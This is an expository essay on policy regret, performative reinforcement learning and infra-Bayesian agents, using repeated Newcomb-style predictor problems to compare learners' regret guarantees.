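Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by always taking some other act. The standard definition holds the environment's responses fixed and changes only the learner's acts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this definition loses its meaning when the environment responds to what the learner does. They propose **policy regret**, which is how much more the learner would have earned by following a fixed policy from the start.

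In a 100-round version of Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the predictor fills the opaque box in the first round. In each later round, it expects the agent to repeat its previous choice.

| Policy | Earnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $100,000,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,100,000 | $0 | $98,900,000 |

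Ordinary regret favours the two-boxer for the same reason that state-by-state dominance does. Given the same boxes, the one-boxer could have had $1,000 more in every round by taking both. Policy regret compares what each policy would have earned from the boxes it would have faced. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and this example shows that it doesn't.

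Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar point with their own version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent that one-boxes with probability p has an ordinary regret of p²/4. An agent that minimised its regret would never one-box and would get the lowest reward available. Arora and colleagues add that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low even while doing badly, by repeating an act that lowers the reward for every act in the next round, so that the alternatives look equally bad.

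### One first move that costs everything

No learner can keep its policy regret low against every possible predictor. Suppose an agent presses a left or a right button in each of 1,000 rounds and faces one of two predictors. One charges the agent $1 in every later round if its first press was left, and the other does so if its first press was right.

When the agent first presses a button, it has no evidence about which predictor it faces. If it presses left with probability p, it loses $999p on average to the first predictor and $999(1 − p) to the second. At least one of these is $499.50 or more. Always pressing right loses nothing to the first predictor, and always pressing left loses nothing to the second. So the agent's policy regret is at least $499.50 with one of them, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no later press makes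 any difference.

Arora and colleagues prove this by choosing one of two predictors based on the learner's first-move probabilities, much as one might design a problem to target a known decision theory. But the same two predictors work against every learner.

A guarantee becomes possible if the predictor responds only to recent acts. Arora and colleagues assume that each payoff depends only on the current act and the previous m acts. Their method runs an ordinary learning algorithm but repeats each act it chooses for a block of more than m rounds, and the algorithm is given only the block's average payoff. After the first m rounds of a block, the predictor is responding only to the repeated act, so the average is close to what an agent would earn by always choosing that act.

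The paper applies this method to a standard algorithm called EXP3, with k acts, losses between 0 and 1, and T rounds. The main term of its bound on policy regret is (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With two acts, a memory of one round (m = 1) and a million rounds, the algorithm repeats each act for about 47 rounds, and the main term is about 0.043 per round. This per-round figure falls towards zero as T grows. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, the learner would see that blocks of one-boxing pay nearly $1,000,000 a round and blocks of two-boxing far less.

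*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) gives a more general condition, which allows a predictor to remember everything. An environment is "value-stable" if, roughly, a learner can recover from its mistakes without lowering its long-run average reward. For any countable class of such environments, a single policy gets the best possible long-run average in all of them. The predictors that punish a first move forever make recovery impossible, so they fall outside every such class. Because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, another policy could still earn more over any finite number of rounds.

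### Stable policies and optimal policies

Recent work on "performative" reinforcement learning studies the same problem. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces, which is much like being ratifiable. It is performatively optimal if it is the best fixed policy when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound that holds however the environment responds to the policy, even if it changes abruptly. The learner starts by choosing at random in each state, then repeatedly raises the probabilities of acts with higher values, giving more weight to states it visits often. After T rounds, the mixture of all the policies it has used has a "local" stability gap of at most √(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)², where S is the number of states, A the number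 of acts and γ the weight on each later step's reward relative to the one before. This gap measures how much the learner appears to gain from changing its acts while visiting each state as often as before.

A learner can have a small gap and still earn little. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always has the higher value, so this learner moves towards always two-boxing. Its gap disappears, but it ends up with the lowest-earning fixed policy.

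A large gap doesn't mean that a rival earns more, either. Under the "global" gap, the alternative policy can change which states the agent reaches, and Mandal gives a problem in which no mixture can remove this gap. In a simple case, the agent must survive two stages and chooses between the same two acts at each. One act is safe at both stages, and the other is always fatal. The environment sets the safe act to be the one that gives the agent's policy the lower chance of survival.

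An agent that chooses at random survives a quarter of the time, and no fixed policy does better. An agent that always chose act 1 would die every time, because the environment would make act 2 safe. But if small changes in the random agent's policy make each act safe half the time, it appears that the agent would survive half the time by always choosing act 1.

Mandal also bounds the global gap when the policy can change each transition probability only within a limited range. The bound never falls below γε/(1 − γ)³, where ε measures that range. Mandal calls such a floor unavoidable, but the proof covers only learners with a limited number of trials. The example in the proof has a single real choice, so the local and global gaps coincide, and by Mandal's first theorem the gap would vanish with enough rounds.

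Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best fixed policy instead. Their algorithm slightly changes the policy in various directions, measures what each version earns in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better ones. It gets within any small error e of the optimum after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/e⁴. The proof needs four assumptions:

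- The rewards and transition probabilities change only by limited amounts when the policy changes slightly.
- The rates of these changes also vary smoothly.
- The agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency under every policy.
- The agent gets a bonus for choosing randomly that is large enough to outweigh the environment's response to its policy.

The bonus changes which policy is optimal. In Newcomb's problem, with the payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bonus required by Chen and Huang's formula is so large that the "optimal" policy one-boxes only slightly more than half the time. That policy would earn less than 8 on the original scale, where always one-boxing earns 10. But the formula's condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the same method should work here with a much smaller bonus because the objective has only one peak.

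### Learners that plan for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian agents keep a set of hypotheses without giving all of them probabilities, and judge each policy by its worst expected result across the set. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. Over 1,000 episodes, it followed the best policy, one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxing when it was below. This shows that comparing whole policies avoids the value-based learner's mistake. It doesn't show that the agent can learn how a predictor behaves, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy.

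Aryal and colleagues tested learning in a problem without a predictor, where one of two options had a higher payoff but sometimes carried a risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 in risky worlds, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that assigned risky worlds a probability of only 1%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, while a Bayesian agent with the right probabilities had 0.4. They acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

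*formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* extends the approach to transparent boxes and blackmail. Claims that infra-Bayesian learners converge in repeated predictor problems usually require a condition called pseudocausality. This condition holds if there is an optimal policy P such that any other policy is also optimal when all the histories possible under that policy are consistent with P.

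Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor violates this condition. An agent that would take both boxes when both are full never sees them full, so it misses the million even though its actions never differ from what an optimal agent might do on finding one empty. If the predictor sometimes fills both boxes by mistake, the agent will occasionally take both full boxes, which the optimal policy never does. The problem then satisfies the condition, so a small chance of error can make a predictor easier to learn about.
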